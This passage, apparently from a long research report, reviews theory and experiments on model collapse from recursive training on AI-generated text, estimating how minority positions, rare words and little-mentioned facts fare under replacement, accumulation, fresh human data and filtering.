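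Every class started with about a tenth of the images, so the winning classes began with an advantage in users' preferences, not in numbers. Those preferences also changed very slowly in these runs, moving 1% of the way toward the model's average output each round. When Wei and colleagues varied this rate, it mainly affected how fast preferences moved, and one class still took over. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of starting preferences than for conformity.

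### When selection favors the minority

Selection on content can help a rare view as easily as it can harm one. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, the output people like best eventually dominates, however rare it is at first. If people choose between two candidates each time, and prefer a text for the 1% position to one for the majority position in 60% of direct comparisons, the retention factor starts at about 1.2. The position would make up more than half of the corpus after 25 generations. A filter that rewards novelty can have the same effect, because a rare argument is more likely to be new to the people or programs that judge it.

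Removing duplicates can also raise a minority's share. Suppose 400,000 of the 990,000 majority documents are near-copies of other documents, while the 10,000 minority documents are all distinct. A filter that deletes the copies raises the minority's share from 1% to about 1.7%, even though it doesn't assess opinions. If the minority's text consisted mainly of copies of one statement, the same filter would nearly erase it.

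A committed minority can also publish more. If holders of the 1% position publish twice as much model-written text per person as everyone else, the odds in its favor double each generation, and it becomes the majority after seven. An organized group could also choose outputs specifically to shift the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that, in image experiments, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from malicious selection of its outputs.

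Such advantages have to outweigh whatever works against the position elsewhere in the loop. While the position is rare, its holders can exactly offset a decoding factor of 0.8 by publishing 25% more than everyone else. Conformist copying is harder to overcome. If half the population adopts the majority view among three sources, a very rare view loses about half its share each round. Its holders would then have to publish more than twice as much as everyone else for the view to gain ground.

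## What human text in the training mix changes

Most of the calculations so far assume that a model's output replaces the whole corpus. The main theoretical objection to the claim that recursive training erases minority views is that collapse depends on this assumption. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that Meta's training sets grew more than tenfold from Llama 1 to Llama 3. Human and machine-written text presumably both accumulate in such collections.

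Developers can keep human text in the training mix by retaining what they have or collecting more. Some theorists have proved that these practices prevent collapse, and others have proved that mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent it. These results are compatible because the theorists define "collapse" differently and make different assumptions about the errors in synthetic text.

### Keeping the old text

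Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the best-known case for accumulation. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far. Error on held-out stories rose from round to round when each dataset replaced the last, but it stayed level or fell when the data accumulated, at every model size and at sampling temperatures of both 0.3 and 1. A purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one only slowed the rise in error, so the benefit came from the original text and not from volume alone. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this test contained no human writing and little variety of opinion to lose.

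They also proved a result for linear regression, in which each model fits a linear rule to noisy data and then generates new data from that rule with fresh noise. After n rounds of replacement, the squared error is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of input variables and T the number of examples per round. Under accumulation, the factor n becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so it moves the fit by 1/i of its own noise and adds 1/i² to the squared error. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times that of the first model under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation.

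In this theorem, collapse means error that grows without limit. Each model differs from the previous one only by random noise, which is as likely to raise the fit as to lower it. For a minority position, that corresponds to a retention factor of 1. A limit on error does little to protect a rare position anyway, because losing it completely barely changes the average error.

One experiment suggests that minor details can disappear even when the original data stays in the training mix. Researchers trained image generators on 200,000 photographs of faces. When they added generated images to the photographs, the error still rose, though much more slowly than when generated images replaced the photographs. The generated faces continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories.

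*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the argument to maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. Accumulation prevents collapse even as the real share of the data falls toward zero, if certain standard assumptions hold and the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, maximum likelihood can, in artificial cases, learn correctly from real data and still collapse arbitrarily quickly on synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulation kept training stable but produced a worse final model than training on real data alone.

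### Adding new human text

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a training loop that keeps all old data and adds a new batch each round. A fraction α of each batch is human data, and the rest comes from the latest model. They describe collapse as deteriorating performance and increasingly distorted or less diverse output. They prove that the model converges to the true distribution, which is a stronger result than avoiding collapse.

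The speed of convergence depends on α, the share of human data, and on r, the model's own learning rate. A model trained on n real samples has an error of at most a constant times n^(−r), so at r = 0.5, four times the data halves this bound. After t rounds of the contaminated loop, the error is at most a constant times t^(−r) if α is greater than r, and t^(−α) if α is smaller. Contamination therefore changes the rate only when α is smaller than r. Cutting the guaranteed error tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at a rate of 0.5, but 10 billion times as many at a rate of 0.1.

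This theorem protects rare positions in the long run. The distances it covers include total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. If that gap goes to zero, every position's share returns to its true value. But the guarantee isn't useful for a 1% position until the gap is well below one percentage point, which could take very long if α is small.

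The theorem also rests on two assumptions. The first is that the distance is convex, meaning that the distance to a blend of two distributions is no greater than the same blend of the two distances. Most common measures meet this condition. Only the second assumption matters for minority positions. It requires that the learner recover any distribution in a broad class, given enough samples from it. A model that halves the share of every rare position violates this assumption however much data it is trained on, so the theorem covers only models whose retention factors approach 1 as data grow.

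Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out preference tuning and the selection and editing of model output before publication. They also note that the usual likelihood-based training objectives don't directly satisfy the theory's assumptions.

In one test, a pretrained language model was fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text, with 0%, 10% or 100% real text in each round. With no real text, the variety of words and short phrases in the output fell almost to zero. With 10%, most of that variety remained, and the model's predictions of held-out Wikipedia text kept improving. A count of distinct phrases can't show whether any particular content kept its share. Tests that track rare words and facts at 10%, 30% and 50% fresh text address that question more directly.

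### One real data point

A striking result against collapse comes from *Lost in Retraining* (2025), which Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. They study exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve and the biased coin. When such a model trains by maximum likelihood only on its own output, the averages that define it drift until they reach an absorbing state, just as an item's share does. Collapse here means reaching that state, where the output has lost most of its variability.

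A single data point from the true distribution in the training data prevents model collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) adds that this holds even when machine-generated points infinitely outnumber it.

A question with two sides can be treated as a biased coin. Suppose that in each generation the model writes a million documents and the developer adds one human document, drawn at random from writing in which 1% takes the minority view. If that view dies out, a human document brings it back after 100 generations on average. The view's long-run average share is exactly 1%.

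The position's share varies widely around that average. The standard approximation for the Wright–Fisher model with one newcomer per generation gives the long-run share a beta distribution with parameters 0.02 and 1.98. The position would spend about 85% of the time below 0.01% of the corpus and only about 7% of the time above 1%. Rare, long spells of dominance would bring the average up to 1%. "No collapse" here means that the position is never gone for good, even though it can be nearly absent most of the time.

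The swings would also take on the order of a million generations, so in practice a position with 10,000 documents doesn't need the extra human document to protect it from them. The extra document does almost nothing against selection. With s = 0.5, one human document per million would leave the minority position with an expected 0.02 documents in the whole corpus.

The same team found two other remedies: regularization, which penalizes extreme parameter values, and maximum a posteriori estimation, which combines the data with a prior belief. In an article for Marsili's institute, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, Foffano quotes him as saying that these methods are already in use "in many realistic cases". A prior works roughly like a few imaginary data points. It keeps every outcome possible, but an outcome's eventual share reflects the prior and not what people wrote.

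The evidence so far comes from simple models. The researchers saw a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a small type of neural network. They still hope to test the principle on larger and more complex models, according to King's College London.

### Why mixing can still fail

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They also study regression, but on a fixed mixture of real and synthetic data. The synthetic examples follow a slightly different rule from the real ones, and the difference between the two rules does not shrink as the dataset grows. Collapse means that larger training sets stop improving the model. With plenty of data, the mixture adds an error of about

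q² × tr Δ,

where q is the synthetic share of the data and tr Δ (the trace of Δ) measures the total mismatch between the rules. More data of the same mixture can't remove this term, and weighting the data differently helps only if it removes nearly all synthetic examples.

*Strong Model Collapse* reports that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning an added error that remains however much training data is used. "Strong" refers to this persistence, not to the size of the error. The added error is a ten-thousandth of tr Δ when 1% of the data is synthetic, and a quarter of tr Δ when half of it is.

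The conflict with the positive results comes down to whether synthetic data keep a systematic error. In the loop of Wang and colleagues, the model improves every round, so its output gets closer to the truth. In the regression of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the errors are random and accumulation averages them out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a lasting mismatch, and selection against a position is a mismatch of this kind. If a share q of a corpus comes from a model with retention factor s, a position that holds p₀ of human text holds

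(1 − q)p₀ + q × s × p₀

of the mixture. It falls short by q(1 − s)p₀, and the square of that shortfall grows with q², like the extra error in the regression. When q = 1% and s = 0.5, a 1% position falls to 0.995%, which nobody would notice. When q = 50%, it falls to 0.75% in one round, before any feedback.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study rare items explicitly in *A Tale of Tails*. They assume that items, which can stand for words or skills, follow Zipf's law, meaning the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−β). Finite samples and decoding methods such as nucleus sampling remove items beyond some rank k from model output. They treat collapse as a change in the scaling law, the rule by which error falls as data grow. With synthetic data alone, the error levels off.

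In their simplest model, any fixed proportion π of human data eventually makes the error start falling again, but only after the training set reaches a size of about k^β/π. With β = 1.5, k = 1,000 and 2% human data, that is about 1.6 million samples, up to a constant factor. After that, the error falls at the usual rate, about as if the model had trained on the human samples alone. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text, and mixing in 2% of the original data significantly reduced the degradation.

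The simplest model Dohmatob and colleagues study is a lookup table, which answers correctly about an item if it has seen the item once. This test suits a recorded fact, such as the silt survey in the dam example, but it doesn't measure how common each view is. For text, where several continuations can follow the same context, they find that the recovery theorem no longer holds in pure form. Training on a mixture and testing on clean data leaves an error at least as large as the distance between the two distributions. For a minority position, that distance is the share of the text it has lost.

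They also considered buying human data from the missing tail, the items ranked beyond a cutoff k. This data restores the original scaling law if it starts close to k. If it starts at some fixed multiple of k, it is "worthless", because the items in between are still missing. Similarly, a collection of only the most obscure writing could miss the moderately uncommon positions that models had dropped.

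### A 1% position under four designs

The following figures are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose a position appears in 1% of human documents and the retention factor stays at 0.5.

In the first illustration, fresh human text makes up a fraction f of each generation's corpus and the latest model's output makes up the rest. The position's share p then changes from one generation to the next according to

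p(new) = f × p₀ + (1 − f) × s × p(old).

The minority view's share stops changing at p* = f × p₀ / (1 − (1 − f)s). With f = 30%, this is 0.3% / 0.65, or about 0.46%, and the share comes close to that level within five or six generations.

In the second illustration, developers start with one human batch, add a synthetic batch of equal size each generation, and keep everything. Adding a batch to a corpus of n batches multiplies the position's share by (n + s)/(n + 1). With s = 0.5, a corpus of ten batches, nine of them synthetic, has a share of 1% × 1.5/2 × 2.5/3 × … × 9.5/10, or about 0.35%. The share then declines roughly as a power of time, n^(s − 1). Here that is 1/√n, so a corpus with 100 times as many batches has about a tenth of the share.

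The table compares these designs with replacement and with a combination, in which developers keep everything and 30% of each new batch is human.

| Synthetic generations | Replacement | Accumulation | 30% fresh human text | Accumulation with 30% fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.75% | 0.65% | 0.83% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.63% | 0.53% | 0.75% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.45% | 0.46% | 0.65% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 0.35% | 0.46% | 0.60% |
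| 99 | practically 0 | 0.11% | 0.46% | 0.49% |

Accumulation alone does better than fresh text at first, because the original batch is still a large part of the corpus, but fresh text is ahead by the fifth generation. The combination starts highest but approaches the same 0.46%, because the old human text shrinks as a share of the corpus. This is Wang and colleagues' loop with selection added, and it converges to less than half of the true share. With s = 1, it would keep the full 1%.

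The share at which a 1% position settles depends on both f and s:

| Fresh human text per generation | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 0.46% | 0.81% | 0.96% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.91% | 0.98% |

These are shares of the training corpus. The minority position is rarer in the model's output, because the retention factor s applies once more. With 30% fresh text and s = 0.5, 0.23% of the model's documents take the minority side.

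Human text therefore keeps a position from disappearing, but the position can still end up under-represented. Its settled share can never fall below f × p₀, even if models never express it, so with 30% fresh text, a position that started at 1% settles at 0.3% or higher. That floor matters because retention factors often fall as a position gets rarer. In the earlier example of two positions and a temperature of 0.8, the minority would settle near 0.36%. Accumulation sets a floor on the number of documents expressing the position, but not on its share. If each batch has a million documents, the position would grow from 10,000 documents to about 35,000 by the tenth batch, while its share fell by almost two-thirds.

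Evidence that appears in only a few documents needs a different kind of protection from minority positions. People who still hold a position restate it in new documents, but they don't repeat the figures from the old silt survey unless somebody looks them up. Keeping old training data as new data is added preserves both reports of the survey, but after ten batches of a million documents they would be two among ten million.

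### When human writing changes too

Both illustrations keep the position's share of human text at 1%, which assumes that model output doesn't influence what people write. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data come from a source with a constant bias, training converges to the biased distribution. If people who read mostly model-written text took the minority side in only 0.5% of new documents, the settled share would fall from 0.46% to 0.23%. If developers corrected the bias in later data, training would still converge to the true distribution, but no faster than the bias was corrected.

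An archive of older writing can't shift in this way. The position's share of it stays at 1% whatever people write later, but the archive contains no newer arguments. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* describes a design that keeps the original real data in the mix and adds only the latest model's output. If real data make up 30% of that mix, the position's share settles at the same 0.46%.

The boundary between human and synthetic text is unclear. Wang and colleagues point out that people and AI systems now write many articles, posts and programs together, over several rounds of drafting and editing. A person may choose the position while a model supplies the arguments and wording. Such a document can count fully as fresh human text for its position but hardly at all for its arguments, so the same corpus may have a high f for positions and a low f for arguments.

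## Experiments on rare words and facts

Experiments that recursively train models on AI-generated text can test whether the models lose rare content as the calculations predict. Most of these experiments measure only a model's average error, but a few count rare words or facts directly.

### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, by continuing its training on Wikitext-2. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block as a prompt and had it write the next 64 tokens. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

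Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on model output were worse by 20 to 28 perplexity points. The degradation was minor when each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, but that version made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the extra human text wasn't the only difference.

In one sample, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that such repetition might be causing the collapse, so they penalized repeated phrases. The later models did even worse, with about double the original perplexity.

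The experiment can't show how much of this was due to chance, because the models produced text using a five-way beam search, a form of selection that acts in every generation.

Two other design choices probably made the losses smaller. The prompts came from the original Wikipedia text in every generation, so rare names could keep reappearing in the training data. The researchers also started each new generation from the version of the previous model that did best on original validation text, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced without this step.

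### Counting rare words

Le ran the loop without beam search or human prompts and counted the words that disappeared. The main experiments use a word trigram model, which predicts each word mostly from the two words before it. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on the same amount of text, for 12 generations. Le also ran the loop on *Moby-Dick*, with five runs of each version. Le defined rare words as those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent, and coverage as the share of them still in the training text, relative to generation 0.

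| Training text in each generation | Coverage, *Origin* | Coverage, *Moby-Dick* | Growth in perplexity, *Origin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 0.20 | 0.18 | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 0.49 | 0.47 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 times |

Chance alone explains these losses. Le simulated drift without training a model, by drawing words at random according to their frequencies in the previous corpus. The simulation's coverage never differed from the trigram model's by more than 0.028. The simulation also fits the earlier calculation that a word that appears once has about a 14% chance of lasting 12 generations.

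The accumulation design guarantees coverage of 1.00 because nothing is ever removed from the corpus. Perplexity still rose about as much as it did with 50% fresh text, presumably because most of the accumulated corpus was model output.

Fresh text preserves more words than it contains. A 10% fresh sample includes only 15% of Darwin's rare words, but coverage levels off near 49% because model output carries over words from earlier samples. Le describes the process with an equation:

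q(new) = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q(old).

Here q is the share of items still in the loop, φ is the chance that fresh text supplies an item, and σ is the chance that model output passes the item on when fresh text doesn't supply it. The last term, u, is the chance that the item has become false in the meantime, which is zero for words.

In the run with 10% fresh text, φ is 0.15, so a settled coverage of 0.49 implies that σ is about 0.82. If σ stayed at 0.82 without fresh text, coverage would fall to 0.09 after 12 generations. Measured coverage was higher, at 0.20, because σ varies with the number of copies and the words that survive are mostly those with many copies. Le therefore uses the drift simulation for words and the equation for facts. The equation also tracks only whether an item is present, so it would show no change if a position fell from 10,000 documents to 100.

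Neural networks sometimes lose rare words faster than drift predicts and sometimes more slowly. A tiny network that writes one character at a time kept only 4% of its rare words after six generations, because it misspelled most of them in the first generation. With 30% fresh text in its training data, it kept 41%.

Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikitext-2 for ten generations, starting from the original pretrained weights each time and sampling at a temperature of 1 without prompts. With only model output as training data, the model kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Le attributes the difference mainly to the pretrained weights, which retain words missing from the latest corpus. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102, so a model can get worse without beam search.

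These figures describe the training text. To measure the model itself, Le fine-tuned OPT-125m on research abstracts written after its pretraining, with 30% fresh text in each generation. Le then compared this model with one trained only on fresh text, using the probabilities each gave to words in new human abstracts. On average, the recursively trained model gave rare words about 0.62 times the probability that the comparison model did, and frequent words about 0.81 times.

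The pattern also appears in larger models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about seven billion parameters, on their own output for ten generations. They tracked 50 types of English sentence construction, divided into four groups by frequency. In LLaMA-2, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most frequent kept 88%. Rare irregular verb forms also gave way to regular ones. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, while the common form "went" mostly survived all ten.

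Rhetorical questions and clefts, such as "it was the silt that filled the reservoir", were among the first constructions to disappear. Writers use these to challenge a reader or stress a contrast, so their loss could make arguments blander without removing any position. These models used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.8, so selection and drift both contributed to the losses.

### Filters that remove rare words and filters that keep them

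Developers often filter synthetic text before training on it. Le tested several filters on the trigram models by generating twice as much text as needed and keeping half.

| Sentences kept | Coverage, *Origin* | Coverage, *Moby-Dick* | Growth in perplexity, *Origin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.20 | 0.18 | 7.7 times |
| Most probable under the model that wrote them | 0.24 | 0.21 | 7.9 times |
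| Most probable under a separate reference model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 11.2 times |
| Closest match to phrases in human text | 0.03 | 0.02 | 107.5 times |
| Those with more rare words | 0.56 | 0.44 | 12.3 times |

Two of these filters eliminated nearly all the rare words, though they seem like sensible ways to keep synthetic text close to human writing. Sentences that resemble existing text tend to use common words in common combinations. The filter that favored rare words kept many of them but also kept the errors around them, so perplexity grew faster than with no filter.

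Filtering output by the model's own probabilities made little difference for the trigram models but a substantial one for OPT-125m. Keeping the half of OPT-125m's output with the highest probability under the model cut rare-word coverage to 0.05, compared with 0.57 for a random half. The number of distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words also fell, from 940 to 267. Both versions started with the same model and discarded the same amount of text, so this is good evidence that selecting probable text can do far more damage than discarding text at random.

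Filtering out text that communicates poorly can also reduce the losses. Guo and colleagues had a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, score each passage on how well the model could answer questions from it, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning. They trained on the top 70%. Irregular verb forms declined by 15% over ten generations, compared with 43% without a filter. The filtered text also stayed above its starting level on a measure of how consistently similar meanings took similar sentence forms. On that measure, a random 70% did no better than no filter.

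The two papers measured different things, so their filters aren't directly comparable. Neither paper scored text on the opinions it expressed. Still, a filter that favors typical text seems more likely to remove an unusual argument than one that checks whether the argument is coherent.

### Facts that few documents mention

A model can bring back a lost word that it learned in pretraining, but an obscure fact may exist only in the corpus. Le therefore invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 real or made-up cities, and fine-tuned OPT-125m on sentences such as "X lives in Y". Some people appeared much more often than others. Le counted an answer as correct if the model gave the person's current city the highest probability, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

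| Group | Number of people | Mentions per corpus | Accuracy at generation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mentioned | 200 | Hundreds | 0.99 |
| Middle | 800 | A few | 0.65 |
| Least mentioned | 1,000 | About one | 0.31 |

Le then ran the loop for ten generations, restarting from the pretrained weights each time. In the later generations, accuracy over all 2,000 people averaged 0.11 with 10% fresh text, 0.19 with 30% and 0.32 with 50%, compared with 0.55 for a model that always trained on fresh text.

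The paper doesn't break these later accuracies down by group, but it reports that accuracy on the most-mentioned people barely declined. If it stayed at 99%, those people account for about 198 of the 380 correct answers in the run with 30% fresh text. The other 1,800 people, who were mentioned less often, would then account for about 180 correct answers, an accuracy of 10%, compared with 46% at generation 0. For the run with 10% fresh text, the same calculation gives them an accuracy of about 1%, which is no better than guessing.

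Models that continued from the previous generation's weights did much better. With 30% fresh text, their accuracy was 0.65, higher than the accuracy of the model trained only on fresh text, because each generation added new facts to those it already held. This advantage shrank when facts changed. When Le gave each person a 40% chance of moving to another city in each generation, accuracy fell to 0.28, and the models gave an outdated city for 21% of people. The restarted models had an accuracy of 0.12 and gave outdated cities for 8%.

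A loop can therefore damage evidence by repeating it after it has become wrong. If a new survey corrected the silt figure in the dam example, model output could keep repeating the old one. Le's equation, with φ and σ measured while facts did not change, predicted the accuracy of restarted models on changing facts. The average error was about 0.02 for the middle group and 0.01 for the least-mentioned group.

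Le also asks where fresh text would come from if people could consult an AI instead of finding things out themselves. In the mathematical model, a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it is valued at c, so people who do their own research gain 1 − c. Others ask the AI until its accuracy falls to 1 − c, where both choices give the same gain. If c is 0.3 and 5% of facts change per generation, fresh text settles at about 12% of the corpus. An AI that always states the majority answer in its corpus needs about 32% fresh text to reach the same accuracy, because the new answer must first become the majority answer. Le hasn't tested this part with trained models or real users.

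In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. They tested it on questions in five subjects, including US history and world religions. Accuracy fell sooner with more synthetic text. At 100%, accuracy approached random guessing as the output became incoherent. At 25% and 50%, the model often stayed fluent and confident while its answers became wrong. On a question about Spanish motives in the Americas, the model trained on 25% synthetic text initially gave the right answer a probability of 0.999, but by the sixth generation it gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.936.

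Accuracy on Keisha and colleagues' US history test also depended on the prompt. It collapsed by the sixth generation when the prompt included sample questions and answers, but not until the eighth when the prompt asked for a short answer. A fact that seems lost under one prompt may therefore still be obtainable with another. The researchers did not sort their questions by how often the facts appear in text, so their results don't show that rare facts disappeared first.

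Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, fine-tuned two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 to answer medical questions from research abstracts. In one arm, each generation trained on the previous generation's answers, while in the control every generation trained on the same 5,000 human answers. The researchers scored how well the diseases named in the models' answers matched those in expert-labeled answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. After three rounds, the score of the three-billion-parameter model had fallen by 0.13 in the recursive arm and risen by 0.01 in the control, so repeated fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the decline.

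The recursive model's answers also grew from an average of 42 words to 60, while a smaller share of the diseases and chemicals they named appeared in the abstract. The larger model declined more than the smaller one, though Bhandari and Lingthep caution against treating this as a general rule. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, and only two runs per model. Their score counts a disease as missing if the model uses a synonym for it, so some of the decline may reflect changed wording.

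### Several models sharing one corpus

Each of these loops contains one model, but text on the web comes from many. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington compared ecosystems of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each ecosystem. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it equally again for the next round of training.

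A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. Sixteen models started with high perplexity because each had little text, but they improved over time. Averaged over ten rounds, perplexity was lowest with four models for both OPT-125m and GPT-2.

The optimal number of models increased with the number of rounds, and it rose from four to 16 when Hodel and West used a version of OPT with 350 million parameters. Replacing 10% of the model output with real text in each round helped the single model most but changed the optimal number only slightly.

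Hodel and West suggest that text from another model can teach a model something its own output can't. This resembles the earlier point that errors partly cancel when independently trained models contribute to a corpus. Their other explanation is that each model in a larger ecosystem trains on less text, which helps once that text is bad. In the main experiment, they used beam search and measured perplexity but didn't count rare items. The models differed only in which random part of the data they received, so the result doesn't show what would happen if developers trained models on the writing of communities that disagree.

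### From rare words to positions

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, describes the empirical research as fragmented, with inconsistent scope and varying measures of collapse. The experiments are also small, which makes their results easy to misread. A word that appears once in one of Le's 30,000-word corpora would, at the same frequency, appear about 500 million times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1. Drift would not threaten a word with that many copies, so the trigram results apply only to items with a few copies in the whole corpus.

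A larger corpus gives no such protection against filters. Training loops with models of 125 million parameters can't measure how strongly real developers' filters act against unusual content.

None of these experiments includes disagreement. In Le's invented world, each person has one true city at a time, and every fresh sentence states it. The accuracy measure counts only the model's most probable answer. If 3% of the sentences about someone named a different city, that minority claim could vanish without changing the score.

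With a small change, the same setup could test minority positions. The researcher could give each person two disputed cities in a fixed ratio, such as 97 to 3, and record the probability the model assigns to the rarer one in each generation. Dividing that probability by the rarer city's share of the training text would give the retention factor. Varying the number of mentions while keeping the ratio fixed would show how much of any loss came from drift and how much from selection.

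## Experiments on political lean and social groups

A few recursive-training experiments measure something closer to a viewpoint than rare words or facts are. Two teams labeled each model generation's output by political lean, and two more tracked how models treat social groups, such as men and women in the same profession.

### Twenty generations of web text

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the results of recursive training depend on the human text used. They used two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs. In generation 0, they fine-tuned a model on 8,000 human texts. In each later generation, they added 4,000 texts to a growing pool, some written by the model and some new human text, and trained the next model on 4,000 texts drawn from the pool. Every generation started from an unmodified pretrained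 model, which the researchers picked from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon models). They ran the loop for 20 generations, five times for each version of the experiment.

The main variable was the synthetic ratio, the share of each new batch that a model wrote. A much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the quality of texts from 0 to 100. To measure diversity, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

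On the larger tweet collection, quality and diversity barely changed over the generations at a ratio of 1/16. Losses in both grew at 1/8 and 1/4 and were about the same at every ratio from 1/2 upward.

The result at 1/16 is weak evidence about minority positions. Suppose a position appears in 1% of human text and has a retention factor of 0.5. With 15/16 human text, it settles at about 0.97% of the corpus, almost unchanged, but the models take the position in only about 0.48% of their own texts. The first model would already show nearly all of that loss, so comparing the last generation with generation 0 would not reveal it. The plateau in diversity also does not imply a plateau for rare positions. With the same retention factor, the settled share would fall from 0.67% at a ratio of 1/2 to 0.40% at 3/4.

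Results also differed between collections. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, while three of the other collections lost little relative to generation 0. Wikipedia text deteriorated most at intermediate ratios of human to synthetic text. Kovač and colleagues suggest that models learn more readily from text that resembles what they would have written. A model trained on a half-and-half mixture would then largely ignore the human half and learn from only a small amount of synthetic text. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with whole numbers, in which the models favored even numbers and the human data contained only odd ones. If this explanation is right, fresh human text protects a position less than the text's share of the corpus suggests.

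### Which human text holds up

To find out which properties of the human text matter, the researchers divided four of the collections into 800 clusters and ran the loop on each cluster at ratios of 1/8 and 1/4. They used regression to relate six properties of the clusters to the losses in quality and diversity after 20 generations. The most consistent result was that clusters with a more varied vocabulary lost more of both. Clusters of higher-quality text lost less of both.

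Clusters with a wider range of meanings kept more of their quality. But in the regression on all the data, a wider range did not significantly protect diversity, although it did in some individual collections. Questions on which people make many different points might therefore degrade less than questions on which they make the same point in many different words. This is only a guess, because the distance between embeddings depends heavily on subject matter, so a text supporting a dam and a text opposing it may be closer to each other than either is to a text about football.

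Kovač and colleagues also mixed clusters from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 200 combined corpora and prompted the models to write for each platform separately. They tested 108 possible links between a property of the human text on one platform and a loss on the same platform or another. Of the 21 statistically significant links, only three connected different platforms. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results among the 72 cross-platform links, so the experiment gives practically no evidence that text on one platform affects model output for another.

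If views behave the same way, a view's popularity on a forum would do little to preserve it in a model's encyclopedia articles. But this experiment measured only quality and diversity, and the researchers studied political lean separately.

### Senators' tweets

For that test, Kovač and colleagues used about 95,000 tweets that US senators wrote in 2021. The Llama judge scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. The researchers split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing sets and built five human corpora, in which left-wing tweets made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the total.

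The direction of change depended on the average lean of the human corpus. When the corpus leaned far left or far right, the models' tweets moved toward the center. When it leaned moderately left, the tweets moved further left. When it leaned moderately right, the tweets crossed the center and ended up on the left. This reversal shows that recursive training doesn't always favor the side that starts with the advantage.

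The researchers then sorted the generated tweets into eight groups by score. The share of neutral tweets rose, the shares at both extremes fell, and the shares of milder left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed roughly the same. The share of non-political tweets increased only slightly, so the models kept writing about politics but took sides less strongly. The leftward shift was more pronounced when the researchers left out the neutral tweets. They suggest that there are two tendencies, one toward neutral text and one toward left-wing text. The four pretrained models gave similar results when each was used for a whole loop, though Falcon moved somewhat further left and Llama less far.

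This is the best evidence so far that recursive training can weaken the expression of political positions. It isn't evidence that minority positions vanish, because an extreme score measures how partisan a tweet is, not how rare its position is. In a corpus of only left-wing senators' tweets, strongly left-wing statements could be common. The decline in extreme scores might also reflect a change in tone. A senator's demand to repeal a law and a mild remark that the law has problems can express the same position, but the judge might give them very different scores.

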